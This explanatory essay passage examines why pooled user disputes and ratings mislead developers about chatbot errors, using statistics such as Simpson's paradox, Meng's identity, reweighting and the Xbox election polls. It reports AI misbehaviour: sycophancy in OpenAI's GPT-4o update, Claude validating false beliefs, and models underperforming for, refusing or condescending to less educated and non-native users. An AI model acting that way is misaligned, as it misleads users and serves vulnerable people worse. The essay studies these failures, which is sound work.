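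A 10% chance of error is odds of 1 to 9. A dispute after a challenge multiplies those odds by 1.2, giving 1.2 to 9, or a chance of about 12%. For a dispute to raise the developer's estimate to 50%, users would have to dispute wrong answers nine times as often as right ones. None of the estimates is close to that ratio, and the lowest is compatible with a dispute being no evidence of error at all.

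Being contradicted still has a larger effect on whether users push back than being given a wrong answer. They were 2.5 times as likely to push back after a challenge as after an endorsement, a larger ratio than any in the table.

Disputes seem to be stronger evidence when the assistant has agreed with the user, though the ranges overlap. This is probably because people have no stake in objecting to an answer that confirms what they thought. If someone asks "It's 31 January, isn't it?", gets a yes and then writes back to question it, they have probably found something out, perhaps by checking the tax office's website.

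Huang also reported rates that include messages in which users say the assistant misread them ("I meant ..."). Including these messages raises all four dispute rates but barely changes the ratios, which are 1.3 after challenges and 1.7 after endorsements.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

The split by correctness was not part of Huang's original plan, and it is the least certain part of the study. Two models judging the same challenges agreed with a kappa of only 0.52. For challenges, "incorrect" often meant that the assistant's objection or refusal was unwarranted rather than factually wrong. Users can recognize an unwarranted refusal without knowing any facts, so the ratio for factual errors could be lower.

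Mistakes in judging correctness tend to pull the ratio towards 1 because they mix the two groups. Suppose users dispute 30% of wrong challenges and 15% of right ones, a ratio of 2. If 200 of 800 challenges are wrong, and the judging model mislabels 60 of those as right and 60 of the right ones as wrong, the measured dispute rates would be 25.5% and 16.5%, a ratio of about 1.5. Huang's true ratios may therefore be somewhat higher than those in the table. The second model's larger figure is consistent with that, but its range is wide because its labels cover only 80 correct challenges and 64 incorrect ones.

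The counts also leave out everyone who didn't reply. A dispute's value to a developer depends on what share of the people who saw a wrong answer, including those who closed the chat, disputed it. In a random subset of 300 conversations, counting the people who left as not pushing back lowered the pushback rates from about 20% to 14% after challenges and from 8% to about 7% after endorsements. The ratios would stay the same if people were equally likely to leave after right and wrong answers, but they are too high if the best-informed users tend to leave when they spot an error.

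Averaging over many subjects could be a bigger problem than any of these. Suppose two subjects have equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On the first, where errors are easy to spot, users dispute 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a ratio of 4. On the second, where a myth is popular, they dispute 10% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a ratio of 0.5. The combined rates are 25% and 15%, a ratio of 1.7. A developer who applied 1.7 to both subjects would give too little weight to disputes on the first and wrongly count disputes on the second as evidence of error. Huang's sample is too small to divide by subject, so it doesn't show what the ratio would be for tax deadlines.

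The conversations come from a single collection, and 1,588 of the 1,821 date from 2023 and 2024. If newer models make fewer errors, and the remaining ones are harder to notice, the reporting rate may have dropped since then. The false dispute rate may have changed too, and nobody has repeated the measurement on more recent conversations.

### What users write in their disputes

A likelihood ratio based only on whether a user disputed an answer ignores what the user wrote, and the content matters. In the 2026 experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a model judged that only 47.9% of the negative feedback from real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It counted factual errors, logical flaws, safety problems and missing crucial information as relevant to everyone. It excluded matters of taste, such as a request for a shorter answer, and anything specific to one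 person's circumstances.

Complaints are weaker evidence that an answer is wrong when they include requests that reflect only one person's wishes. Suppose that 3% of readers of a wrong answer complain about its content, as do 1% of readers of a right one, so that a content complaint is three times as likely when the answer is wrong. Another 1.3% of readers of any answer ask for something to suit themselves. If one answer in ten is wrong, slightly under half of all complaints would concern content, as in the researchers' data. A complaint of any kind would be only about 1.9 times as likely when the answer is wrong (4.3% against 2.3%). If the developer removed the personal requests first, the ratio for the remaining complaints would again be 3.

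The complaints that remain after that sorting can still be wrong. For example, a user who insists that last year's tax deadline still applies is claiming a factual error that would affect all users, but the user is mistaken.

The second finding is that feedback helps models repair answers. The researchers took 500 difficult questions, mostly in programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model made four flawed versions of each answer: one swapped cause and effect, one deleted an essential detail, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a logical condition. A large and a small model then revised the 2,000 flawed answers, with and without simulated user feedback. The table shows how often the revision fixed the planted error.

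| What the feedback contained | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong with it | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The middle rows come from a smaller sample. A bare "Wrong." improved the large model's score by only about three points, and when the planted error reversed cause and effect, the model did worse with that feedback (79.6%) than with none (84.8%). A reply that gives the correction, such as "No, the deadline moved to 28 February", is much more useful to a model than "That's incorrect", even if both users are equally likely to be right.

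User feedback from real conversations also helped. Across 1,000 cases, the large model resolved the issue 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it, while the small model did so 53% and 26% of the time. This evidence is weaker because a human and the automatic checker agreed on whether an issue had been resolved at a kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

These experiments disagree with Liu and colleagues, who found that answers regenerated from scratch scored higher than answers revised using users' feedback. Don-Yehiya and her co-authors attribute the disagreement to the scoring, because automated judges often gave higher scores to revisions that left the error in place. Both results could also be partly right, if feedback improves the point the user raised while the rest of the answer gets less attention. When the researchers classified the changes, revisions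 with feedback contained more substantive corrections and fewer stylistic changes.

Neither experiment tests what happens when the user is mistaken, which is the case that matters most for a pooled count. The simulated users had been told about the planted error, so all their objections were correct. With real feedback, the check was whether the revision did what the user wanted, so a model that changed a correct tax date to last year's because the user asked for it would have counted as a success. The improvements show what a model can do with an objection that someone has already established is correct.

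A written dispute can make it easier to establish whether the answer was wrong, because it often contains a specific claim. A message that gives 28 February as the correct date barely raises the probability of error if its likelihood ratio is 1.2, but the developer can check that date on the tax office's website in a minute.

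## How selection distorts pooled pushback

Ranking answers by how many disputes they drew can put a correct answer above a wrong one, even if every kind of user disputes wrong answers far more often than right ones. A developer with thousands of disputed answers can't check them all and would naturally start at the top of that ranking.

Suppose 10,000 people see each of two answers. Answer A correctly explains how a sole trader claims tax relief on a van. Most of its readers have run a business for years, and 80% are confident users like those invented in earlier sections. Answer B gives first-time filers the wrong tax deadline, and 90% of its readers are deferential. Confident users dispute 30% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones, while deferential users dispute 2% of wrong answers and 0.5% of right ones.

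| | Answer A (right) | Answer B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident readers | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Disputes from them | 640 | 300 |
| Deferential readers | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Disputes from them | 10 | 180 |
| All disputes | 650 | 480 |
| Share of readers who disputed | 6.5% | 4.8% |

All 650 disputes about answer A are mistaken, and all 480 about answer B are justified. A developer who investigated only the answers that more than 5% of readers disputed would check A and miss B. Dividing the disputes by the number of readers doesn't help, because both answers had the same number of readers.

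Individual disputes are reasonable evidence that an answer is wrong. A confident user is 3.75 times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one, and a deferential user is 4 times as likely. The ranking fails because A has many confident readers and B has many deferential ones, and a confident reader is four times as likely to object to a right answer as a deferential reader is to object to a wrong one (8% against 2%). If half the readers of each answer were confident, A would draw 425 disputes and B 1,600. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or flips when the groups are combined.

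The audiences have to be very different for the ranking to flip. With these dispute rates, A draws more disputes only if

$$\text{confident share of A's readers} > 20\% + 3.73 \times \text{confident share of B's readers}$$

If 10% of B's readers are confident, the reversal requires more than 57% of A's readers to be confident. If more than about 21% of B's readers are confident, the reversal can't happen, whatever the mix of A's readers. Gaps that large are plausible when A and B answer different questions, since the people asking about van relief are mostly not the ones filing for the first time. They are much less likely when a developer shows two versions of an answer to randomly chosen halves of the same users. But a smaller difference in audiences can still make B look only slightly worse than A when it is much worse.

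### Why more disputes don't help

With few readers, chance sometimes corrects the ranking, so that the wrong answer draws more disputes than the right one. The table shows roughly how often this would happen if users respond independently and the makeup of each audience stays the same.

| Readers of each answer | Expected disputes (A, B) | Chance that B draws more |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5, 4.8 | about 24% |
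| 1,000 | 65, 48 | about 4% |
| 10,000 | 650, 480 | less than one in ten million |

A developer with 100 readers per answer would rightly have little confidence in the ranking. With 10,000, the difference would be highly significant on a standard statistical test. The extra data reduce the random error but not the error caused by differences between the audiences.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how large such an error is. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, considers anyone who estimates the average of something in a population from the people who happened to respond. The error, meaning the average among respondents minus the average among everyone, is always

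$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here *f* is the share of the population that responds, and σ is the standard deviation of the value, which measures how much people differ. ρ is the correlation between the value and whether a person responds, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is zero if the value has no linear relationship with responding, positive if people with high values respond more, and negative if they respond less.

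The formula is an identity, so it holds for any set of responses without assumptions about why people answered. To derive it, let *R* be 1 for people who respond and 0 for everyone else, and let *G* be the value. The average among respondents is the mean of *R* × *G* divided by the mean of *R*, and the mean of *R* is *f*. Subtracting the population average gives

$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{mean}(RG)}{f} - \text{mean}(G) = \frac{\text{covariance}(R, G)}{f}$$

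A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The standard deviation of *R* is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and dividing that by *f* gives the middle term of the identity.

For pushback, let the value be 1 if a user is satisfied with an answer and 0 if not. Suppose half of the 10,000 readers are satisfied, 3% of readers respond, and the correlation is −0.05, which most researchers would call tiny. The error is

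$$-0.05 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.97}{0.03}} \times 0.5 \approx -0.14$$

About 36% of the people who respond are satisfied, compared with 50% of all readers. About 2.1% of satisfied readers respond and 3.9% of dissatisfied ones do, which is a small difference in absolute terms.

Meng converts such errors into an effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average. For a large population it is approximately

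$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{0.03}{0.97} \times 400 \approx 12$$

The number of responses doesn't appear in this formula. The responses are worth about 12 random ones whether 300 of 10,000 viewers respond or 300,000 of 10 million do. But the usual 95% margin of error would be about 5 points with 300 responses and 0.2 points with 300,000, so the developer would report 36% with great apparent precision when the truth is 50%. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people surer of a mistaken estimate.

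His main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, responses from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's support no more accurately than a random sample of about 400.

The correlation in pushback data is probably far more negative than −0.05. As reported earlier, the feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted had about 15 negative cases for every positive one. If 80% of all users were satisfied (an invented figure) and 3% gave feedback in that 15-to-1 ratio, the correlation would be about −0.32. The feedback would then be a worse guide to overall satisfaction than asking one random user, no matter how many responses it included.

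Reducing the correlation helps more than raising the response rate. In the example with 12 effective responses, doubling the response rate to 6% would raise the number of effective responses to about 26, while halving the correlation would raise it to about 49. But developers can't calculate the correlation from the disputes, because everyone in the data responded. They need an outside measurement of what the whole population thinks.

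The identity also measures only the error in estimating users' opinions. If all 10,000 readers of answer B gave a verdict, *f* would be 100% and the error would be zero, but most of the first-time filers would still say the wrong deadline was fine.

### A large survey that was worth fewer than ten responses

In 2021, researchers had a rare chance to measure the error in big surveys, because the US government was counting vaccinations. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Valerie Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count. Valerie Bradley is a statistician, not the philosopher Bradley in the last section.

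| Survey | Typical size | Overestimate of first-dose uptake, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4 points |

In April, a week of Delphi–Facebook data was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 responses. The small Axios–Ipsos survey drew its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and gave people without home internet a way to take part. Its margins of error contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

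Pooled disputes overstate how many answers are bad, and the vaccine surveys suggest they may also rank answers wrongly or distort trends. The errors of the two large surveys grew between January and May, so they exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. In March, Delphi–Facebook's ranking of the states by uptake had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's, where 1 means the same order. By May the correlation had risen to 0.78. A biased source can therefore rank well at one time and badly at another, and only comparison with the CDC's count showed when the survey's ranking was poor.

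The survey also had advantages over a pool of disputes. Facebook invited a random sample of its active users, all respondents answered the same question, and people know whether they have been vaccinated. Nobody invites chatbot users to dispute an answer, and many don't know whether the answer is right.

### Errors where disputes are rare

In the two-answer example, the wrong answer happened to reach the deferential users. It would be more worrying if models tended to give deferential users worse answers, because the pool would then contain the fewest disputes from the users who received the most errors.

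Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this at MIT in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put a short biography of the supposed user before each of 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions, all multiple choice. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, a small open model from Meta.

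On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they were given no user biography. On the science questions, Claude's accuracy dropped most clearly, while GPT-4's drop was too small to be significant. Users who were both less educated and non-native speakers got the least accurate answers overall. Country of origin made little difference for highly educated users, except that Claude did worse for users from Iran.

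Users could see some of the failures. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it had no user biography. Of its refusals to less educated users, 44% contained condescending or mocking language. Claude often withheld answers that it gave to other people. Users who get a refusal know that something is missing but may not notice a plausible wrong answer, so the two kinds of failure would show up very differently in a pool of disputes.

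These models are old and the set-up was artificial. Language models wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers say these may be caricatures that exaggerate the results. Real users rarely introduce themselves before a multiple-choice question, but the researchers note that chatbots with a memory feature keep details about users and apply them to later answers.

Newer studies point mostly in the same direction but differ on the size of the effect.

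- *Who's Asking?* (2025) added descriptions of the person asking to factual questions. Models were less accurate for people with a basic reading level than for advanced readers, particularly Anthropic's Sonnet models, which sometimes directed weaker readers to simpler material at the cost of accuracy.
- *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) had models answer questions written in the styles of different people. Education and native language were strongly related to performance on two question-answering tests. On one of them, the people whom one model served badly tended to be those whom other models served badly (a correlation of 0.84), so a user who compared two chatbots might get errors from both. On the other test there was almost no such pattern.
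- Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated real Chinese requests for help with writing into English at several levels of fluency and gave 5,000 of the versions to 34 open models. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

Zhou and colleagues found a small effect on the quality of writing rather than factual accuracy. The models corrected spelling and grammar mistakes, which people can often spot, but copied weaker vocabulary and organisation, which are harder to notice. Someone who writes English with difficulty will have trouble telling that the reply is also poorly organised.

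Some evidence points the other way. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found that the accuracy of the most capable models differed by at most 0.8 points between demographic personas. One model lost five or six points under every persona, so having a persona mattered more than which one it was. However, the paper treats personas mainly as a way to draw out a model's knowledge, so it is weaker evidence about how models treat different users. In *Who's Asking?*, both sceptical and credulous personas got less accurate answers than no persona. Sceptical users presumably dispute answers more, so some of the extra errors would occur where disputes are common.

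How often users meet errors also depends on what they ask for. In Potts and Sudhof's analysis of WildChat, failures were more common among the most skilled users, who attempted harder tasks. The MIT study held the questions fixed, so its results concern who gets a worse answer to the same question and don't establish which users meet the most errors in everyday use.

If models do err more often for deferential users, this severely distorts a pool of disputes. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers to confident users, 10% of them wrong, and 10,000 to deferential users, 15% of them wrong.

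| | Confident users | Deferential users |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Justified disputes | 300 | 30 |
| Mistaken disputes | 720 | about 43 |
| All disputes | 1,020 | about 73 |

In this example, which uses invented error rates, deferential users get 60% of the errors but write 9% of the justified disputes. Confident users write 14 times as many disputes in total, so a developer who used the pooled disputes to find where the model fails would direct nearly all the repair work to the users the model already served better. No study has measured both the errors and the disputes of the same groups.

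### When the pool trains the model

Distorted pooled pushback can mislead developers. If they also use it to train the next version of the model, the distortion changes the model's answers.

Suppose a developer rewards a model for answers that draw few disputes. Training usually compares different answers to the same request, so the difference between A's and B's audiences matters less than how the same user would react to each answer. In Huang's WildChat data, users pushed back less after an endorsement than after a challenge, even when the endorsement was wrong and the challenge was right. A model that learned only from disputes would therefore learn to agree with everyone.

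Huang's rates come from different conversations, so they don't prove how any particular user would have reacted. No developer is known to train a model on disputes alone, but one company has described what happened when it gave users' ratings more influence.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several reward signals score the model's responses during training, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the response, among other things, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up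 and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT.

OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The update also changed how the model used its memory of users and more recent data, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

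The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let qualitative concerns block a release even when user tests look good.

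Selection explains only part of the model's sycophancy. Users choose whether to rate an answer, so the ratings that trained the model were a skewed sample. But the trial also compared versions on broader measures, including usage patterns, and the people in it seemed to like the sycophantic version too. If so, a representative sample of ratings might still have favoured it, because users were rating how an answer felt at the time, and flattery is pleasant.

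Ratings on Claude show something similar on a larger scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, leading them to value judgements that aren't really theirs, or leading them to act in ways that don't fit their values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's theory that relatives are spying on them, declaring a partner toxic, and writing a break-up message for the user to send word for word. In about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300.

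The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for beliefs, values and actions alike. The share was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements, often with regret. But it was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief.

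Someone who regrets sending a message that Claude drafted can come back and complain, although many probably don't. Users who still believe a false theory are unaware of the error, and these ratings show that they can add approval to the pooled feedback as well as stay silent.

Anthropic warns in its summary of the study that people who give ratings may not represent its users and probably rate conversations that stood out as very good or very bad. Sharma and colleagues add that each rating covers a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less compliant answer. The higher ratings could partly reflect the kind of person who has these conversations, although the pattern held in every subject area the researchers checked.

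The makeup of a feedback pool can also change over time. The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, possibly because models got better at ordinary tasks and fewer people complained about basic failures. If 100 ratings in one month concern failures such as broken code and 5 concern disempowering conversations, the disempowering share is about 5%. If the failures halve and nothing else changes, that share rises to about 9%. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this had happened, whether the users who gave ratings had changed, or whether people had become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

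They also tested whether a preference for such conversations carries over into training. A preference model predicts how people would rate answers, and developers use its scores as a reward. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering replies, such as by asking it to make a personal decision for the user. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each prompt and checked which ones scored highest with a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the rate of disempowering ones.

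That result is partly reassuring because the preference model didn't favor disempowering replies as strongly as the raw ratings suggest, but it didn't discourage them either. The prompts were artificial, and the program that judged the replies was inconsistent, so the true effect could differ. This test is compatible with the GPT-4o episode if the harm depends on how much weight users' ratings get compared with other signals.

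### Whether a model that yields teaches users to push

If a chatbot gives way when people object, they may learn that objecting works and do it more often, including when they are wrong. This is conjecture, because nobody has published an experiment that gives some people a yielding chatbot and others a firm one, then measures how often each group later disputes correct answers.

Some evidence supports the idea. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people adjusted their trust in an AI adviser when they learned after each discussion whether it had been right. Chatbot users seldom find out whether an answer was right, but they see immediately whether pushing back changed it, so they could quickly learn whether pushing back works. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, Claude was more often sycophantic when users pushed back.

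The closest evidence on users' behaviour comes from Sharma and colleagues. In conversations that risked distorting beliefs, users typically asked for validation, got it, and built further claims on it, with little pushback on either side. In most of the groups of conversations they examined, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. The researchers looked at single conversations, so they couldn't see whether anyone carried the habit into the next one. They suggest, as one of several possible explanations for the rising trend, that new models may set off feedback loops by changing who uses Claude, who gives ratings and how people behave.

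The opposite effect is also plausible. A user who sees a chatbot abandon a correct answer after one "Are you sure?" may conclude that its agreement is worthless and stop asking it questions. An accountant who tests it this way might go back to the tax office's website, and the pool would lose a user who can judge answers better than most.

If users did learn to push back, the two-answer example would get worse. Suppose confident users came to dispute 16% of right answers instead of 8%, and 34% of wrong ones instead of 30%, because most of the extra disputes come from people who want agreement. Answer A, which is correct, would then draw 1,290 disputes, about two and a half times the 520 for answer B, which is wrong. Confident users would be only about 2.1 times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one, down from 3.75, so the developer would have more disputes but each would be weaker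 evidence of an error.

A yielding model can also look better than a firm one without anybody learning anything. If a user insists on last year's deadline and the chatbot gives in, the log contains one dispute. If the chatbot holds to the correct date, the user may object twice more. Suppose all 650 people who dispute answer A would behave this way. A count of messages would show 1,950 disputes for the firm model and 650 for the yielding one, even though the yielding model told all 650 people something false. Counting people instead of messages would remove that difference, but the users the yielding model misled would still leave satisfied.

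## Correcting by reweighting

In the last section's example, the correct answer A drew more disputes than the wrong answer B because most of A's readers were confident users and most of B's were deferential. A developer who knows whether each reader is confident or deferential can correct for this difference by reweighting, which means counting some responses more and others less so that the sample matches a known population.

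### Giving both answers the same audience

The simplest method is post-stratification. The developer divides users into groups, works out the average response in each group, and combines the averages in the proportions of a chosen population:

$$\text{post-stratified estimate} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat{y}_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

Here $\hat{y}_j$ is the average response in group *j*, and $N_j$ is the size of that group in the population. The developer can compare two answers using any population, as long as it is the same for both. The table uses an even mix of confident and deferential users.

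| | Answer A (right) | Answer B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute rate, confident readers | 8% | 30% |
| Dispute rate, deferential readers | 0.5% | 2% |
| Dispute rate, actual readers | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| Dispute rate in an even mix | 4.25% | 16% |
| Rate expected from its actual readers if the answer were right | 6.5% | 1.25% |

In the even mix, B draws almost four times as many disputes as A. B would draw more in any mix, because both kinds of user dispute B more than A. If 10% of users were confident, the dispute rates would be 1.25% for A and 4.8% for B, and if 80% were, they would be 6.5% and 24.4%.

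The last row keeps each answer's actual audience and shows how many disputes those readers would send if the answer were right. For B, that is 8% of the confident tenth plus 0.5% of the rest, or 1.25%. B's actual rate is 3.8 times that, while A's is exactly what its readers would send for a correct answer, so only B stands out. This comparison needs more information than the even mix does, because the developer has to know how often each kind of user disputes right answers, and can learn that only by checking some answers. But it provides a benchmark, whereas the even mix shows that B draws more disputes than A but not whether 16% is high for a correct answer.

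Reweighting reduces precision. If only 100 people had read each answer, about 10 of B's readers would be confident, and those 10 would carry half the weight in B's reweighted rate. Reweighting would raise the standard error of B's rate (the typical size of its random error) from about 2 points to about 7.

The 16% also isn't the share of B's readers who got a wrong answer, because readers who believed the date didn't object, and reweighting can't add the missing objections.

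### Weighting by the chance of a response

If a group has 5,000 members and 50 of them respond, post-stratification in effect lets each respondent stand for 100 people. That weight is 1 divided by the group's response rate. Inverse-probability weighting extends the idea to individuals, each with their own probability of responding, called a propensity:

$$\text{weighted estimate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \text{ responded}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

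*N* is the number of people in the population, $y_i$ is person *i*'s verdict and $p_i$ is the probability that they respond. Someone with a 2% chance of responding is usually missing, but counts 50 times when they do respond. Person *i*'s average contribution over many repetitions is $p_i \times y_i/p_i = y_i$, the same as if they always responded. The average of the estimates is therefore the true population average.

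Researchers who study recommender systems, which suggest films or products, use reweighting because people choose what to rate. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) sets out two conditions for it: everybody must have some chance of responding, and the assumed probabilities of responding must be right. If they are wrong, the weight of each person's verdict is multiplied by the ratio of the true probability to the assumed one. If a developer assumes that 1% of a group responds and the true figure is 5%, the group's verdicts count five times as much as they should.

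*Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) notes that the method gives the most weight to ratings that were least likely to appear. This causes problems when a group rarely responds. Suppose 10,000 people see an answer, half of them confident and half deferential, and 10% of the confident users and 0.1% of the deferential ones give a verdict. That produces about 500 verdicts from confident users, each with a weight of 10, and about 5 from deferential users, each with a weight of 1,000. If one of those 5 clicked thumbs-down by accident, the estimate of overall satisfaction would fall by 10 points. If half of each group is satisfied, the standard error is about 16 points, compared with 3 if the same number of verdicts had come evenly from all users. With 1,000 readers instead of 10,000, there would be a 61% chance that no deferential user responded, leaving no verdicts from that group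 to reweight.

The usual remedy is to limit the weights. Schnabel and colleagues show mathematically that overestimating very small probabilities may help, since it can make the estimate much steadier while adding only a little bias. But the bias isn't always small. If the developer capped the weights at 100 in this example, the five deferential users would account for about 9% of the total weight instead of half. The estimate would be steadier because it would mostly reflect confident users' opinions, the same imbalance the weighting was supposed to correct.

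### The Xbox election polls

Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) is a better way to deal with groups that hardly respond. It fits one statistical model to all the responses and uses data from larger groups to improve the estimates for smaller ones, which would otherwise rely on only a few responses.

The best-known example is a poll of Xbox users that Wang, Rothschild and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*. In the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, they conducted 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people, asking how they would vote. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52% of the two-party vote.

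The researchers divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. All combinations of these traits make 176,256 groups, or about two respondents per group, so simple averages would have been useless. They modelled each person's chance of supporting Obama over Romney instead:

$$P(\text{Obama}) = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(\beta_0 + \beta_1 v + b_{\text{state}} + b_{\text{sex}} + b_{\text{age}} + \dots\right), \qquad b_{\text{age}} \sim N(0, \sigma^2_{\text{age}})$$

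The function $\text{logit}^{-1}$ turns any number into a probability, *v* is Obama's share of the state's vote in the previous election, and each *b* is an adjustment for one of the person's traits. A similar model estimated whether the person supported either major candidate. The part on the right pulls each adjustment towards zero, more strongly when there is little data about a category. The estimate for an elderly woman in Ohio therefore draws on all respondents who are elderly, female or in Ohio, even if no elderly woman in Ohio answered the Xbox survey that week.

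The researchers took the group sizes from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters. On the day before the election, their estimate of Obama's national support was off by 0.6 points, and their estimates for the 50 states and Washington DC were off by an average of 2.5 points. Among women over 65, a group Xbox was unlikely to reach, they estimated his support at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

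A developer could use the same approach for disputes, with groups defined by characteristics such as subject, language and account age. This would be easier than election polling in one respect, because the developer can count the group sizes from logs of who saw each answer instead of taking them from an old exit poll. The logs would also need to record the traits that matter.

In other respects the Xbox poll was much easier to correct. Everybody answered the same question, and voters know whom they support. Reweighting also assumes that within each group, the people who respond are like those who don't. Wang and colleagues made this plausible by asking about party and previous vote, which predict how someone will vote very well, but no comparable trait predicts whether an answer about tax is wrong.

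### Traits the developer can't see

Chat logs don't record whether a user is confident, so a developer would have to use a related variable that they do contain, such as whether the user has a paid account. Suppose 70% of confident users and 30% of deferential users have paid accounts, and that payment is otherwise unrelated to disputes. The developer reweights A and B to an even mix of paid and free accounts.

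| | Answer A (right) | Answer B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes from paid accounts | 451 of 6,200 (7.3%) | 264 of 3,400 (7.8%) |
| Disputes from free accounts | 199 of 3,800 (5.2%) | 216 of 6,600 (3.3%) |
| Dispute rate in an even mix of accounts | 6.3% | 5.5% |

The correct answer still has the higher rate. Reweighting moved both rates in the right direction (they were 6.5% and 4.8%), but each account type still contains mostly confident users in A's audience and mostly deferential ones in B's. If the figures were 90% and 10% instead of 70% and 30%, the reweighted rates would be 5.3% for A and 9.2% for B, in the right order. The developer can't tell from the disputes how close the link is, so a table like this one could look like a successful correction.

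Pollsters have had the same difficulty with party affiliation. During the 2012 campaign, most polls showed large swings in support, especially around the first presidential debate. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues found that campaign events changed who answered the polls more than they changed how people intended to vote. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted data from the Xbox panel first for demographic traits and then for party, to show how much of the movement came from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates. Similarly, if a newspaper reported that a chatbot gave wrong tax dates, sceptical users might dispute its answers more for a week or two. The dispute rate would rise even if the answers hadn't changed, and weighting by language or account type wouldn't remove the rise.

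If a developer infers the missing trait from the conversation itself, for example by having a language model rate how confident each user sounds, the grouping will depend on the response the developer is trying to correct, because objecting makes a user sound confident. Potts and Sudhof's models had this problem when they rated users' skill partly by whether the users questioned the AI. Wang and colleagues avoided a version of it by collecting people's traits before their first poll, so that a new Obama supporter couldn't change their stated party to match. A developer could likewise rate users on earlier conversations, though that would leave out new users, who include most first-time filers.

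### When the response depends on the verdict

Even a developer who could see every trait would face the harder problem that verdicts are probably missing not at random, with dissatisfied users more likely to respond than satisfied users who have the same traits.

Suppose 10,000 users get an answer, 80 click thumbs-up and 100 click thumbs-down. The share of users who are satisfied depends on how much more often dissatisfied users respond. If they respond *k* times as often, each negative rating stands for only 1/*k* as many people as each positive one:

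$$\text{true satisfaction} = \frac{80}{80 + 100/k}$$

| Dissatisfied users respond | Satisfied users | Their response rate | Dissatisfied users | Their response rate | True satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 4,444 | 1.8% | 5,556 | 1.8% | 44% |
| 5 times as often | 8,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 5% | 80% |
| 10 times as often | 8,889 | 0.9% | 1,111 | 9% | 89% |

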